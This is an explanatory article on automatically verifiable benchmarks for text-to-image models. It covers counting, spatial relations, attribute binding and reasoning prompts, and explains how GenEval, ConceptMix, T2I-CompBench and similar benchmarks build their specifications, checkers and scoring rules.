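# Benchmarks that automatically check text-to-image models on counting, spatial relations, rendered text and reasoning

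## What these benchmarks measure and how they are put together

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, Qwen-Image or Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, generates an image from a written prompt. Researchers compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a fixed method for scoring the resulting images. In one family of benchmarks, each prompt states requirements, such as "exactly five cups", "the dog left of the car" or a given line of text, and software can check whether the image meets each one.

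These benchmarks use software to check images because human judgement is slow and expensive. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) needed 23,226 human annotations to judge eight models on one older benchmark of 553 short prompts, and each new model would require more.

### One prompt, many images

The same prompt can give a different picture each time. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, 2026) describes a text-to-image model as a function from a prompt to a probability distribution over images, and each run draws one image from that distribution. In a diffusion model, which is a very common design, most of the randomness comes from the starting noise, which the model removes step by step until a picture remains. A number called the random seed fixes this noise, so repeating a prompt with the same seed and settings reproduces the same picture. Changing the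 seed changes details such as where objects appear.

*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) examines how much the seed controls in about 46 million images, which two models generated from 22,512 prompts and 1,024 seeds. A classifier could identify the seed from the image alone more than 99.9% of the time. Images generated from the same seed had objects of similar position, size and depth, even when the wording of the prompt changed slightly.

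The seed also affects whether the picture is right. In *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, Li, Le and colleagues (2024) had Stable Diffusion 2.1, an early model, draw four objects of the same kind in various settings. They made 480 images with each of five seeds and used another AI model to count the objects. The best seed gave the right number in 41.0% of images and the worst in 28.3%. With some seeds, the model tends to use a grid of four, where four objects fit easily. With others, it crowds everything into a small area and leaves objects out.

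By contrast, *VisualPrompter* (2025) reports almost no difference in average score between five seeds on a benchmark of more than a thousand varied prompts. The two results are probably compatible. A seed that suits four objects in a grid has no particular advantage on a prompt about a dog under a table, so the effect of the seed averages out over many kinds of prompt, but not over 480 prompts that all ask for four of something. For any one prompt, a single image is still weak evidence. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) averages scores over four images per prompt, always using the same four seeds.

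### Two older metrics

The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares two collections of images, one real and one generated. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced it for an earlier kind of image generator. The calculation passes every image through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs, and keeps the values from one of its last layers as a summary of what the image looks like. For the real images these values have a mean m and a covariance C (how the values vary together). For the generated images, 50,000 of them in the original work, they have a mean m′ and a covariance C′. FID treats both collections as Gaussian distributions and takes the distance between them:

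FID = ‖m − m′‖² + Tr(C + C′ − 2(CC′)^(1/2))

A lower Fréchet Inception Distance means the set of generated images resembles the set of real ones more closely. Heusel and colleagues showed that the distance rises steadily as images get more noise, blur or black rectangles, so it tracks a kind of quality.

The FID formula does not include the prompt, so randomly shuffling the generated images among the prompts would leave the score unchanged, even if a prompt for cups were paired with an image of a horse. In *Text-Free Learning of a Natural Language Interface for Pretrained Face Generators* (2022), methods that ignored the text achieved a low FID. Following the text can even make the score worse, because images that match a few hundred specific prompts differ as a collection from photographs in general. *CADMA* (2026) calls FID the dominant metric of its kind but notes that it mixes the realism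 of the images with their variety, so a better score could come from either.

CLIPScore does use the text. It relies on CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million images with their captions from the web. One network turns an image into a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the version used here, and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. Training pulls the vectors of matching pairs together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, proposed the cosine of the angle between the two vectors as a score for how well a caption fits an image:

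CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

Here c is the caption's vector and v is the image's. The factor of 2.5 stretches the cosines over the range from 0 to 1, since the observed values ran only from about 0 to 0.4. The metric was built to judge captions written for existing images, but researchers on image generation used it to judge images made for existing prompts.

CLIPScore gives each image a single number, which doesn't show whether the image has, for example, too few cups or cups of the wrong colour. It also has no natural pass mark, so to compare it with human verdicts, Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GENEVAL*, picked the best threshold for each type of task. With that help, CLIPScore agreed with people 80% of the time overall, against 83% for GenEval, their own detector-based benchmark. CLIPScore was slightly ahead on prompts with a single object or a single colour but 22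 percentage points behind on counting, which makes it a fair guide to whether an object is present but a poor guide to how many there are.

### The five parts of a verifiable benchmark

A benchmark that checks requirements one by one has five parts: the prompt, a specification, a checker, a comparison rule and an aggregation. The prompt "three red cups left of a plate" can illustrate each part.

The **prompt** is the only part the image model receives. The **specification** is a machine-readable list of what the prompt requires. In the format of *Imag-Eval* (2026), a benchmark with rules of this kind, the example would look roughly like `{"object": "cup", "count": 3, "color": "red"}`, `{"object": "plate", "count": 1}` and `["cup", "left of", "plate"]`. Whoever writes the specification has to decide things the prompt leaves open, such as whether "a plate" means exactly one and whether all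 three cups must be to the left of it. Benchmarks also differ in what they count as one requirement. Kamath and colleagues break prompts into "atoms", the smallest units that can be right or wrong, and leave out words like "a" and "and". By their method the example has five atoms: cups, three, red, left of, plate.

The **checker** is the software that examines the generated image. It is often an object detector, a vision model that finds objects in an image and gives each one a class such as "cup", a bounding box (a rectangle around the object) and a confidence between 0 and 1. Some detectors also return a segmentation mask, which marks the object's exact pixels. The mask is useful for checking colour because a bounding box around a red cup also includes some of the background. For written words, the checker is usually OCR (optical character recognition) software, which reads the text in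 an image. The checker can also be a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text. For example, it can answer yes or no to the question "Are there exactly three cups?"

A detector outputs a list of boxes, and the **comparison rule** turns that list into a pass or fail. Suppose the prompt asks for three cups, and the detector returns three with confidence above 0.95 and a fourth, really a reflection, with confidence 0.4. If the rule keeps every box above 0.3, the benchmark counts four cups and the image fails. If it keeps only boxes above 0.9, the image passes. For "left of", a rule might compare the centres of the boxes and require a minimum gap. These settings can determine a headline score but are rarely reported with it.

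**Aggregation** combines the verdicts into a score. The strict score is the share of images that meet every requirement. A partial score, which some papers call relaxed or atom-level, gives credit for each requirement met. Four invented images for the example prompt show how much the two scores can differ.

| Image | Cups | Three | Red | Plate | Left of | Strict | Partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
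| Three red cups left of a plate | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1 | 5/5 |
| Four red cups left of a plate | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | 0 | 4/5 |
| Three red cups right of a plate | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | 0 | 4/5 |
| Three blue cups, no plate | yes | yes | no | no | no | 0 | 2/5 |

The same four pictures score 25% under strict scoring and 75% under partial scoring. The last row loses two points for the missing plate, because without a plate the "left of" relation fails too.

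Strict scores fall quickly as prompts get longer. Vatsa and colleagues consider a model that handles counting, spatial relations and negation correctly 70% of the time each. If the three were independent, the model would get all of them right in 0.7³ = 34.3% of images. They argue that the real figure is lower because requirements interfere with one another, so a model that gets the layout right may get the count wrong. Kamath and colleagues tested eight models on GenEval 2, whose prompts have three to ten atoms. The best model scored 35.8% by the strict standard, according to human annotators, although it did well on some individual atoms.

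Whether a strict or a partial score is better depends on what the prompt is for. *GIR-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a strict score for arithmetic puzzles, where the quantities depend on each other and a half-correct answer means that the reasoning failed somewhere. *Easier Painting Than Thinking* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a partial score for its benchmark, T2I-CoReBench, which has about 12 yes/no questions per prompt. With 12 requirements, a model that met each one 60% of the time, independently, would produce a perfect image about once in 500 tries, so a strict score would hardly distinguish between weak models.

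### What "verifiable" promises

A requirement is verifiable if its criterion is objective. Two people who agree on what is in a picture can reasonably disagree about whether it is beautiful, but not about whether it contains three cups. GIR-Bench (Li et al.) includes only tasks with fixed answers for this reason, and describes its results as "reproducible and indisputable".

The scores are reproducible but not indisputable. A benchmark records the number of cups that a checker reports, which may differ from the number in the picture because the checker is usually a trained model that makes errors of its own. In GIR-Bench, the bounding boxes come from InternVL3.5-38B, a vision-language model (VLM), even though the benchmark was designed partly to avoid the biases of using such models as judges. This is still better than asking a VLM whether the whole image is right, because the model only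 has to find the objects and an ordinary program does the comparison.

Detectors make mistakes that people would not. Ghosh and colleagues found that objects with holes confuse the colour check, that overlapping objects of the same kind can merge into one box, and that the detector makes errors on clip art. Kamath and colleagues give the example of "a suitcase under a table", where the two boxes overlap heavily in a correct picture, so a rule that requires separation marks it wrong. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for improving compositional images, includes an audit of 227 of its images that GenEval's checker had failed. GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them, or 83.7%, to be correct. The second judge is also a model, and the audit covered only failures, so it could not find images that were wrongly passed. It still shows that a "fail" may be the checker's mistake, and checker errors can increase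 as image models change.

The check covers only what the specification lists. A picture with three red cups, a plate and an elephant meets every requirement in the example, as does one with ugly, half-melted cups, provided the detector still recognises them. A high score means that the listed things are there, but other measures are needed to assess image quality and detect unrequested extras.

### Two senses of "reasoning"

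Papers on image generation use "reasoning" for two different abilities. The first, which Vatsa and colleagues call "compositional reasoning", is satisfying several constraints at once. The prompt states every constraint, so the model has nothing to work out, and the difficulty is in meeting them all together. The standard example is attribute binding, which means giving each object its own stated property. A model asked for "a red cup and a blue plate" may get this wrong by drawing a blue cup and a red plate, even though both objects and both colours are in the picture.

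The second ability is inferring what must appear in the image from an implicit prompt, which doesn't state it directly as an explicit prompt does. For example, one GIR-Bench prompt describes a photo of ducks and dogs with 4 animals and 10 visible legs. With d ducks and g dogs, d + g = 4 and 2d + 4g = 10, so the picture must show three ducks and one dog. The specification stores that answer, and the image is then checked in the same way as for an explicit prompt.

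Some prompts in T2I-CoReBench require a model to infer something they don't mention. If a fist squeezes a ripe tomato, for example, the image should show juice bursting out. Li and colleagues use "composition" for the explicit elements of a prompt and "reasoning" for only the implicit ones. They divide reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction (inference to the most plausible explanation). Across 38 models, they found reasoning clearly weaker than composition.

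Some prompts fall between stating what to draw and leaving the model to infer it. Another GIR-Bench prompt names a bicycle, a dog, a car and a cat and places the animals on the left and the vehicles on the right. Every object is explicit, but the model has to sort them. Prompt rewriting can also make it unclear which system did the inferring, because a language model expands or solves the prompt before the image model receives it. The image model may then receive only "three ducks and one dog". Rewriting can make a large difference even for explicit prompts. When Kamath and colleagues gave Flux.1-dev expanded versions of the GenEval prompts, its score by human judgement rose from 73.1% to 95.3%. A score with rewriting therefore measures the language model and the image model together, and it is not comparable with a score for the image model alone.

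## Writing prompts whose fulfilment can be checked

Benchmark designers can write a specification and turn it into a prompt, or write the prompt first and work out the specification afterwards. The order largely determines what software can check. A specification such as "cup, three, red" defines what to look for in the picture, while a finished sentence may leave it open. PartiPrompts, a set from 2022, includes among its tests of quantity the prompt "an owl family", which either two or six owls would satisfy.

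### Prompts for human judges

The early prompt sets did not need to specify what to check, because people judged the images. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), Google's paper on its Imagen model, introduced DrawBench, a set of about 200 prompts in 11 categories. Some categories contain requirements that software can now check, such as colours ("A black apple and a green backpack"), counts ("Five cars on the street"), positions ("A car on the left of a bus") and quoted text. Others contain misspelt words, rare words or requests from Reddit, including "A medieval painting of the wifi not working", which no object detector could check.

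To compare two models, a rater looked at eight images from each and chose the set that better represented the prompt, or expressed no preference. A separate question covered image quality. Twenty-five raters judged each category. This method measures which model raters prefer, not how often either one fulfils the prompt. If a prompt asked for five cars and one model always drew six while the other always drew nine, raters might prefer the six, and the result would not show that both models had failed.

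*Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) introduces PartiPrompts and Parti, another Google model. The researchers wrote most of the 1,600 prompts themselves and took about 7% from recent papers. Each prompt has one of 12 category labels and one of 11 "challenge" labels. For example, "7 dogs sitting around a poker table, two of which are turning away" is labelled "animals" and "quantity". Using one challenge label per prompt keeps the analysis simple, but a picture with the right dogs and no table could lower a model's result for quantity. Five people compared each pair of images, and the majority decided. They preferred the 20-billion-parameter version of Parti to the 3-billion one for matching the text on 62.7% of the prompts.

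*GenAI-Bench* (2024) has 1,600 prompts, divided into "basic" and "advanced" levels. Graphic designers who regularly use image generators helped with them. Besides human ratings, the benchmark reports VQAScore, the probability that a VLM answers yes when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes. VQAScore closely matches the human ratings on average, so software can also score images made from free-form prompts. But like CLIPScore, it doesn't identify which requirement the image failed.

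### Templates

DALL-Eval (2022) and HRS-Bench (2023) moved much of the judging from people to software. One DALL-Eval method, which Parti's developers also used, has a captioning model describe the generated image, then measures how much the description overlaps with the prompt. Real photographs scored only 32.5 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap, and Parti's images scored 26.4. This method is a poor way to verify a count because a caption may mention cups without giving their number.

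PaintSkills, the part of DALL-Eval that tests individual skills, uses templates and an object detector to check whether a model can draw a named object, draw the right number of objects and place objects in a stated spatial relation. HRS-Bench has tens of thousands of prompts covering 13 skills in five groups (accuracy, robustness, generalisation, fairness and bias). According to *ConceptMix* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), HRS-Bench's compositional prompts use fixed templates with at most three concepts each.

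A template is a sentence with gaps, such as "a photo of [number] [object]s". A program fills the gaps from lists, and the values it picks specify what the image must show, so nobody has to interpret the sentence. GenEval and T2I-CompBench, both from 2023, also rely on templates. Templates can produce awkward wording, such as "a photo of four broccolis". Each extra requirement needs another gap, so the sentence soon becomes hard to read. None of the earlier benchmarks that Wu and colleagues compared used more than five concepts in a prompt.

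### ConceptMix

ConceptMix also starts with the specification, but a language model writes the prompt from it. The concepts belong to eight categories: objects, colours, numbers, shapes, sizes, textures, styles and spatial relations. The difficulty level, k, is the number of concepts added to a first object, so a prompt at k = 3 has four concepts.

A program samples the k extra concepts. Each has a 1/4 chance of being another object and otherwise comes from one of the other seven categories. The program samples again if there are two styles, or if any category other than spatial relations has more concepts than there are objects. It then attaches each colour, number, shape, size or texture to a random object. GPT-4o chooses the two objects for each spatial relation, and may add an object if there are too few or if "tiny" needs something for comparison. The result is a list of k + 1 statements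 and a machine-readable description of the scene.

GPT-4o then turns this into a prompt in simple words, with instructions to add nothing unnecessary and to avoid vague quantities such as "several". It also rejects impossible combinations, such as a triangle-shaped person, but accepts unrealistic ones that can still be drawn, such as a square cloud or a horse with a glass texture. Wu and colleagues left out actions, since most objects cannot dance or fly, and limited the numbers to two, three and four.

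GPT-4o grades an image by writing a yes/no question for each statement, such as "Is the color of the necklace red?", and answering it in a new conversation. The image gets one point per yes. Wu and colleagues report a strict score, called the full-mark score, and a partial score, called the concept fraction. Because the questions come from the original statements, no software has to break up a complicated sentence, a step that can produce nonsensical questions.

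Separate questions help human judges too. In about 9% of cases, participants' overall verdict on an image contradicted their own answers about its individual concepts. GPT-4o's overall verdict matched the human majority 81% of the time, while pairs of people agreed 85% of the time. Agreement on individual concepts ranged from 91% for objects to 73% for spatial relations, with colours at 86% and styles at 74%. Some kinds of requirement are therefore much easier to check than others, even when each has a yes/no question.

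Writing the prompts with GPT-4o also caused problems. One prompt puts a smartphone in front of a table, and raters could not tell whether the phone had to be nearer than the table's front edge or only had to cover part of the table. Other raters found it hard to imagine a fluffy texture in a cubist picture, a nearly impossible combination that the filter had let through. GPT-4o also sometimes wrote "a single" object where the question only required at least one, so a picture with two would contradict the prompt and still get full marks.

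#### How scores fall as k rises

Wu and colleagues tested eight models on 300 prompts at each level. The full scores are on the leaderboard in Princeton University's *A Compositional Benchmark for Evaluating Text-to-Image Models*. *Correlation-Weighted Multi-Reward Optimization for Compositional Generation* (Wi, Kim and Kim, 2026) reruns the benchmark with newer models, ten images per prompt and a different judge, Qwen3-VL-8B.

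| Model | Judge | Score | k=1 | k=2 | k=3 | k=4 | k=5 | k=6 | k=7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | GPT-4o | strict | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o | strict | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Qwen3-VL-8B | strict | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen3-VL-8B | strict | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
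| Qwen-Image | Qwen3-VL-8B | partial | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The two sets of scores are not directly comparable because the judge changed. Still, at k = 1 and k = 3, the older models that appear in both sets have similar or slightly lower scores in the 2026 results, so a more lenient judge is unlikely to explain Qwen-Image's higher score at k = 7. DALL-E 3 and Qwen-Image score almost the same at k = 1, so a benchmark with only short prompts would not have shown the difference between them.

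Much of the fall in the strict score comes from requiring more concepts to be right at once. At k = 7, Qwen-Image got 79.4% of the eight concepts right on average. If the concepts were independent, it would get all eight right about 16% of the time (0.794⁸ ≈ 0.16), which is close to its strict score of 0.17. Vatsa and colleagues expect interference to lower scores further, but the loss in their example is illustrative, not measured.

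An average can hide interference, though, because prompts differ in difficulty and the easy ones raise the strict score. Wi and colleagues compared ten images of the same prompt and looked for negatively correlated pairs of concepts, where images with one concept right tended to have the other wrong. Such pairs became more common in their baseline models as k rose.

The fall in the partial score is also hard to interpret because the mix of concepts changes with k. Under the sampling rule, before any resampling, objects make up about 63% of the concepts at k = 1 but 34% at k = 7. Including an object is usually easier than getting its number or position right, so the score would fall somewhat even without interference.

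Wu and colleagues suggest that training data explains part of the difficulty. They examined 1,000 captions from LAION-5B, a public collection of web images used to train many models, and kept the 882 that mentioned an object. Of these, 476 included a colour and only 20 a spatial relation. The average caption covered 2.75 of the eight categories. DALL-E 3's scores at k = 1 fit this pattern, since they were perfect for colour but only 0.61 for spatial relations. This match between captions and scores is only a correlation, and OpenAI has not published DALL-E 3's training data.

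### Prompts written by language models

For T2I-CoReBench, Li and colleagues wanted scenes with around 20 visual elements. They considered writing prompts by hand too slow and templates too rigid, and they classed ConceptMix as template-based. ConceptMix does draw its concepts from fixed lists, but its sentences don't follow templates.

Three reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI o3, each wrote 30 prompts for each of the benchmark's 12 dimensions, for a total of 1,080. Their instructions gave the dimension's goal, guidelines for the prompt and rules for dividing the scene into separate questions. People then verified the prompts and the 13,536 questions. Li and colleagues used three models because prompts from a single model might all have the same style and favour an image model with similar training data.

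The prompts are long, averaging 170 tokens, and much more varied than those built from templates, but what they imply can be ambiguous. For example, the squeezed tomato would probably release juice, but a checklist makes the juice a requirement. The correct answer to every question is yes, so a judge model biased towards yes would inflate all the scores.

### Experts as editors

For each prompt in *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a program samples at least three of 56 "facets", the specific things that the benchmark scores. Two language models then draft the prompt in English and Chinese and note how the draft covers each facet. Professional artists discard trivial or ambiguous drafts, rewrite weak ones and check that the prompt tests every facet on its list. The final set has 500 short and 500 long prompts.

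A language model writes the long versions by expanding prompts that the artists have already approved. The expansion can add up to five facets and could introduce new ambiguities. The artists' involvement also extends the benchmark beyond verifiable requirements to qualities such as visual storytelling. A judge model trained on the verdicts of 80 annotators from art academies does the scoring.

### More requirements or harder ones

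Benchmark designers can make a prompt more difficult by adding requirements or by making one requirement harder. Adding a colour, a plate and a position to "three cups" tests whether a model can combine requirements, while changing three cups to nine tests counting. Vatsa and colleagues estimate that counting errors grow roughly as n^β, where n is the number requested and β is between 1.2 and 1.5. Doubling the number would then multiply the error by 2.3 to 2.8, at least until the error rate approaches its ceiling.

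ConceptMix mainly tests how well models combine concepts, so its prompts use numbers no higher than four. GenEval 2 similarly varies the number of atoms in a prompt. Wu and colleagues also made easy and hard variants of ConceptMix to see the effect of harder concepts. They sorted the concepts by how well one model, Playground v2.5, handled each at k = 1. For example, it handled red and green better than brown and black. Other models also scored lower on the hard variant, so the split does not only reflect Playground's weaknesses.

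A low score on a prompt for nine cups suggests that the model has trouble counting, but a low strict score at k = 7 could have many causes. T2I-CoReBench partly avoids this problem by giving each prompt many requirements of the same kind, such as about 25 objects, 20 attributes of one subject or 15 relations. ByteDance's Seedream 4.0 had partial scores of 91.5 for objects, 84.5 for attributes and 75.0 for relations, even though the relation prompts had the fewest requirements.

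*WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) raises the number of concepts and the number of constraints together. Level 1 prompts have one or two concepts and no modifiers, level 3 prompts have five or six concepts and one or two special constraints, and level 4 prompts have at least seven concepts and several constraints. A drop in scores between levels could therefore come from either change.

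### The benchmarks compared

Published comparisons of these benchmarks are not always reliable. Liang and colleagues list GenEval with 3,200 prompts and Qwen-Image-Bench with 5,000, but they have 553 and 1,000. In the table below, human work shifts over time from judging images to checking prompts and training judge models, while VLMs take over most of the image checking.

| Benchmark | Year | Prompts | Source of prompts | Capabilities isolated | Checker | Scoring rule |
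|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrawBench | 2022 | about 200 | researchers, earlier papers, Reddit | 11 categories, including colour, counting, position and text | 25 raters per category | preference between two models |
| PartiPrompts | 2022 | 1,600 | researchers, about 7% from earlier papers | 11 challenges, including quantity and writing | 5 raters per pair of images | majority preference |
| GenEval | 2023 | 553 | templates | objects, counts, colours, positions, attribute binding | object detector, with CLIP for colour | strict, averaged over task types |
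| T2I-CompBench | 2023 | 6,000 | templates and ChatGPT | attribute binding, relations, complex scenes | question-answering model, detector or CLIPScore, depending on category | average per category |
| GenAI-Bench | 2024 | 1,600 | researchers with graphic designers | basic and advanced skills, including negation | raters and VQAScore | average for the whole image |
| ConceptMix | 2024 | 300 per level | sampled concepts, wording by GPT-4o | concept categories at k = 1, combinations above that | GPT-4o, one question per concept | strict and partial |
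| T2I-CoReBench | 2025 | 1,080 | three reasoning models, with human verification | 4 kinds of composition, 8 of reasoning | Gemini 2.5 Flash, about 12 questions per prompt | partial |
| Qwen-Image-Bench | 2026 | 1,000 | language models, with artists as editors | 56 facets, several in each prompt | VLM trained on expert verdicts | facet scores combined into five areas and a total |
| WeGenBench | 2026 | 4,000 | selection modelled on real use, half Chinese and half English | scenarios and capability tags | VLMs, with OCR for text | separate scores for alignment, aesthetics and text |

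## Checking objects and colours with detectors

GenEval, released in 2023 by Ghosh and colleagues, checks images with an object detector. The benchmark became a standard test. Kamath and colleagues list 11 models, from Stable Diffusion 3 to Qwen-Image, whose developers used it as a main evaluation. Each of GenEval's 553 prompts comes from one of six templates.

| Task | Prompts | Example in the template's form | What the image must show |
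|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | a photo of a bench | the object |
| Two objects | 99 | a photo of a book and a laptop | both objects |
| Counting | 80 | a photo of three clocks | exactly that number (two to four) |
| Colours | 94 | a photo of a red bicycle | the object in that colour |
| Position | 100 | a photo of a dog left of a car | both objects, placed as stated |
| Attribute binding | 100 | a photo of a red cup and a blue bowl | both objects, each in its own colour |

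A program filled the templates at random. The object names are the 80 classes of COCO, a collection of labelled photographs that most detectors are trained on, with a few changes for clarity ("mouse" became "computer mouse"). The ten colours exclude grey because grey objects are hard to tell from black or white ones, and because the checker uses grey for another purpose.

### From image to verdict

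The image model generates four images per prompt. For each image, a detector called Mask2Former returns boxes and masks for the objects it finds. GenEval keeps boxes with a confidence above 0.3, except in the counting task, where the threshold is 0.9. When an image contains several objects of one kind, Mask2Former tends to add surplus low-confidence boxes, which would inflate the count. The higher threshold raised agreement with human annotators on counting from a Cohen's kappa of 0.37 to 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

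GenEval then tests whether every object in the prompt is present, which is the only requirement for the two simplest tasks. Extra objects count against an image only in the counting task, where the number of boxes must equal the number in the prompt. An image of three books and two laptops therefore satisfies "a photo of a book and a laptop".

For position, the program compares the centres of the two boxes. If object A has its centre at x_A and a box of width w_A, and B has its centre at x_B and a width of w_B, then A is left of B when

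x_B > x_A + 0.1 × (w_A + w_B)

With a dog 200 pixels wide and a car 400 pixels wide, the car's centre must be more than 60 pixels to the right of the dog's. The margin exists because people don't see merged or nearly merged objects as side by side. "Above" and "below" work the same way with heights. Only the axis in the prompt matters, so a dog high above the car still passes if it is far enough to the left.

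To identify an object's colour, the program crops the image to the object's box, uses the mask to paint everything else in the crop grey, and passes the result to CLIP. For each of the ten colours, CLIP compares the crop with phrases such as "a photo of a red cup" and "a photo of a red object", and the program picks the colour with the highest similarity. Cropping and masking matter most when there are two coloured objects. On attribute-binding prompts, CLIP's agreement with people (measured by kappa) was 0.01 with the whole image, 0.33 with cropping alone, 0.47 with masking alone and 0.49 with both, compared with 0.65 between two people.

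GenEval, by Ghosh and colleagues, marks each image as correct or incorrect, with no partial credit, and records the reason for any failure. A task's score is the share of its images that are correct, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the six task scores. A model that was perfect on the single-object task but failed every image in the other five would therefore score about 17% overall.

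### One prompt, two images

Suppose a model draws two images for "a photo of a red cup and a blue bowl", and the second swaps the colours. The invented values below show what the detector and CLIP might return.

| | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| Cup, detector confidence | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Bowl, detector confidence | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Spoon, detector confidence | 0.41 | none found |
| Cup, similarity to red / blue | 0.27 / 0.20 | 0.19 / 0.28 |
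| Bowl, similarity to red / blue | 0.18 / 0.26 | 0.27 / 0.20 |
| Colours chosen | red cup, blue bowl | blue cup, red bowl |
| Verdict | correct | incorrect |

Both images pass the presence test, and the spoon is irrelevant because the prompt doesn't mention one. The second image fails on colour, so it scores zero, the same as an image with neither object, although it contains both objects and both colours. A partial score that counted cup, red, bowl and blue separately would give it 2/4. Researchers can use the recorded reason for the failure to distinguish this image from one with no bowl and to look for patterns behind the score.

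Ghosh and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 swapped colours much more often than IF-XL, a model from the DeepFloyd research group. They also found that IF-XL tended to put the first object named in the prompt on the left, even though the prompts covered the four directions evenly.

### The first results

IF-XL had the highest overall score in the original tests, 61%. Stable Diffusion XL scored 55% and Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 50%. All three drew single objects correctly at least 97% of the time, but the best score for position was 15%, from Stable Diffusion XL, and the best for attribute binding was 35%, from IF-XL.

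Larger models did better on some tasks but not others. Across three sizes of IF, attribute binding rose from 14% to 17% to 35%, while position went from 10% to 15% to 13%. Ghosh and colleagues also scored real web images, using the four that CLIP matched most closely to each prompt. These images scored 35% overall and 0% on attribute binding, because randomly filled templates produce prompts like "a photo of a blue cow", which hardly anyone has photographed.

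The overall score varied by one or two percentage points between random seeds. Papers on new models often report gains of only two or three points, according to Kamath and colleagues, so some of these gains are close to the noise.

### Where the checker goes wrong

The detector merges overlapping objects and performs poorly on clip art, which looks unlike the photographs in COCO. The colour check can fail on objects with holes because the mask may include the holes, and CLIP may then return the colour of the background showing through them.

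GenEval is also limited to COCO's 80 object classes. It can count people but not their fingers, and it couldn't check "a red cup and a blue plate" because COCO has no class for plates. CLIP assigns each object one of the ten colours, so even a striped or transparent cup gets a single colour name.

More worryingly, the colour check can wrongly reject one model's images more often than another's, so two sets of images with equally accurate colours could get quite different scores. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) tested a GenEval-style judge on images from colour prompts, using only images that people had judged correct. The judge used a newer detector, and another classifier, SigLIP, in place of CLIP. It passed 88.1% of the correct images from a model trained by reinforcement learning, but only 67.5% of those chosen as the best of 16 attempts. That gap of 20.6 points was about 23 points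 with CLIP, so most of the bias isn't specific to CLIP.

GenEval scores matched human judgments well in 2023, but a later audit found that the benchmark underrates newer models. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) therefore concludes that when a model scores below 0.95, its images may not be as flawed as the score suggests.

### T2I-CompBench and its second version

*T2I-CompBench*, also from 2023, covers more kinds of requirement. Its first version had 6,000 prompts in six sub-categories. *T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) extends it to 8,000 prompts in eight, with 700 prompts for training and 300 for testing in each. It adds numeracy and 3D-spatial relations, with detector-based metrics for both. It also tests multimodal language models such as GPT-4V as judges and extends the comparison to 11 image models, including DALL-E 3, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1.

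| Sub-category | Example | Checker without a multimodal language model |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | a green bench and a red car | questions to BLIP |
| Shape | a rectangular clock and a long bench | questions to BLIP |
| Texture | a rubber ball and a plastic bottle | questions to BLIP |
| 2D-spatial | a girl on the left of a horse | detector |
| 3D-spatial (added) | a cat in front of a chair | detector and depth estimate |
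| Non-spatial | one thing wearing, holding or watching another | CLIPScore |
| Numeracy (added) | one pear and three knives | detector |
| Complex | a room with a blue chair, a black table, and yellow curtains | average of BLIP, detector and CLIPScore |

Fixed rules produced some of the prompts and ChatGPT wrote others. This gives them a wider vocabulary than GenEval's, with 2,470 nouns and 33 colours, but some contain nothing definite to check. Kamath and colleagues cite one that begins "The rich, complex flavors of the aged wine tantalized the palate". *CompAlign* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of more complex scenes, criticises T2I-CompBench++ because most of its prompts have no more than two entities.

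#### Multiplying the answers

For attribute binding, T2I-CompBench relies on BLIP, an early vision-language model. One question about the whole prompt ("a green bench and a red car?") invites confusion, because the picture may contain all the right words in the wrong combination. The benchmark therefore splits the prompt into one question per object with its attribute: "a green bench?" and "a red car?" It takes BLIP's probability of answering yes to each and multiplies them:

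score = P(yes to question 1) × P(yes to question 2) × …

For the correct image of the red cup and the blue bowl, BLIP might give 0.92 and 0.88, which multiply to 0.81. For the swapped image, it might give 0.20 and 0.15, which multiply to 0.03. If only the bowl had the wrong colour, the score would be about 0.92 × 0.15 = 0.14. The product works like a soft version of the strict score, because one confident "no" makes the score for the whole image low.

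A correct picture loses points whenever BLIP is unsure, so the average score is not the share of correct images. An average of 0.74 could mean that 74% of images score 1 and the rest score 0, or that BLIP gave 0.86 to every question about every image. A low answer also doesn't show whether the bowl is missing or the wrong colour. Shape is the hardest attribute to check this way, and BLIP can fail when an object's outline is partly hidden or the word for its shape is unusual. Huang and colleagues show errors on prompts such as "An oval sink and a rectangular mirror".

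#### Detectors for place and number

For 2D relations, the detector UniDet, trained on COCO and three other collections, supplies the boxes. The first object counts as left of the second if its centre is further left, the horizontal distance between the centres is greater than the vertical distance, and the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover is below 0.1. The dog floating high above the car would pass GenEval but fail this test.

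For "in front of", another model estimates how near each part of the scene is. The rule requires the first object to be nearer on average and the two boxes to overlap by more than 0.5.

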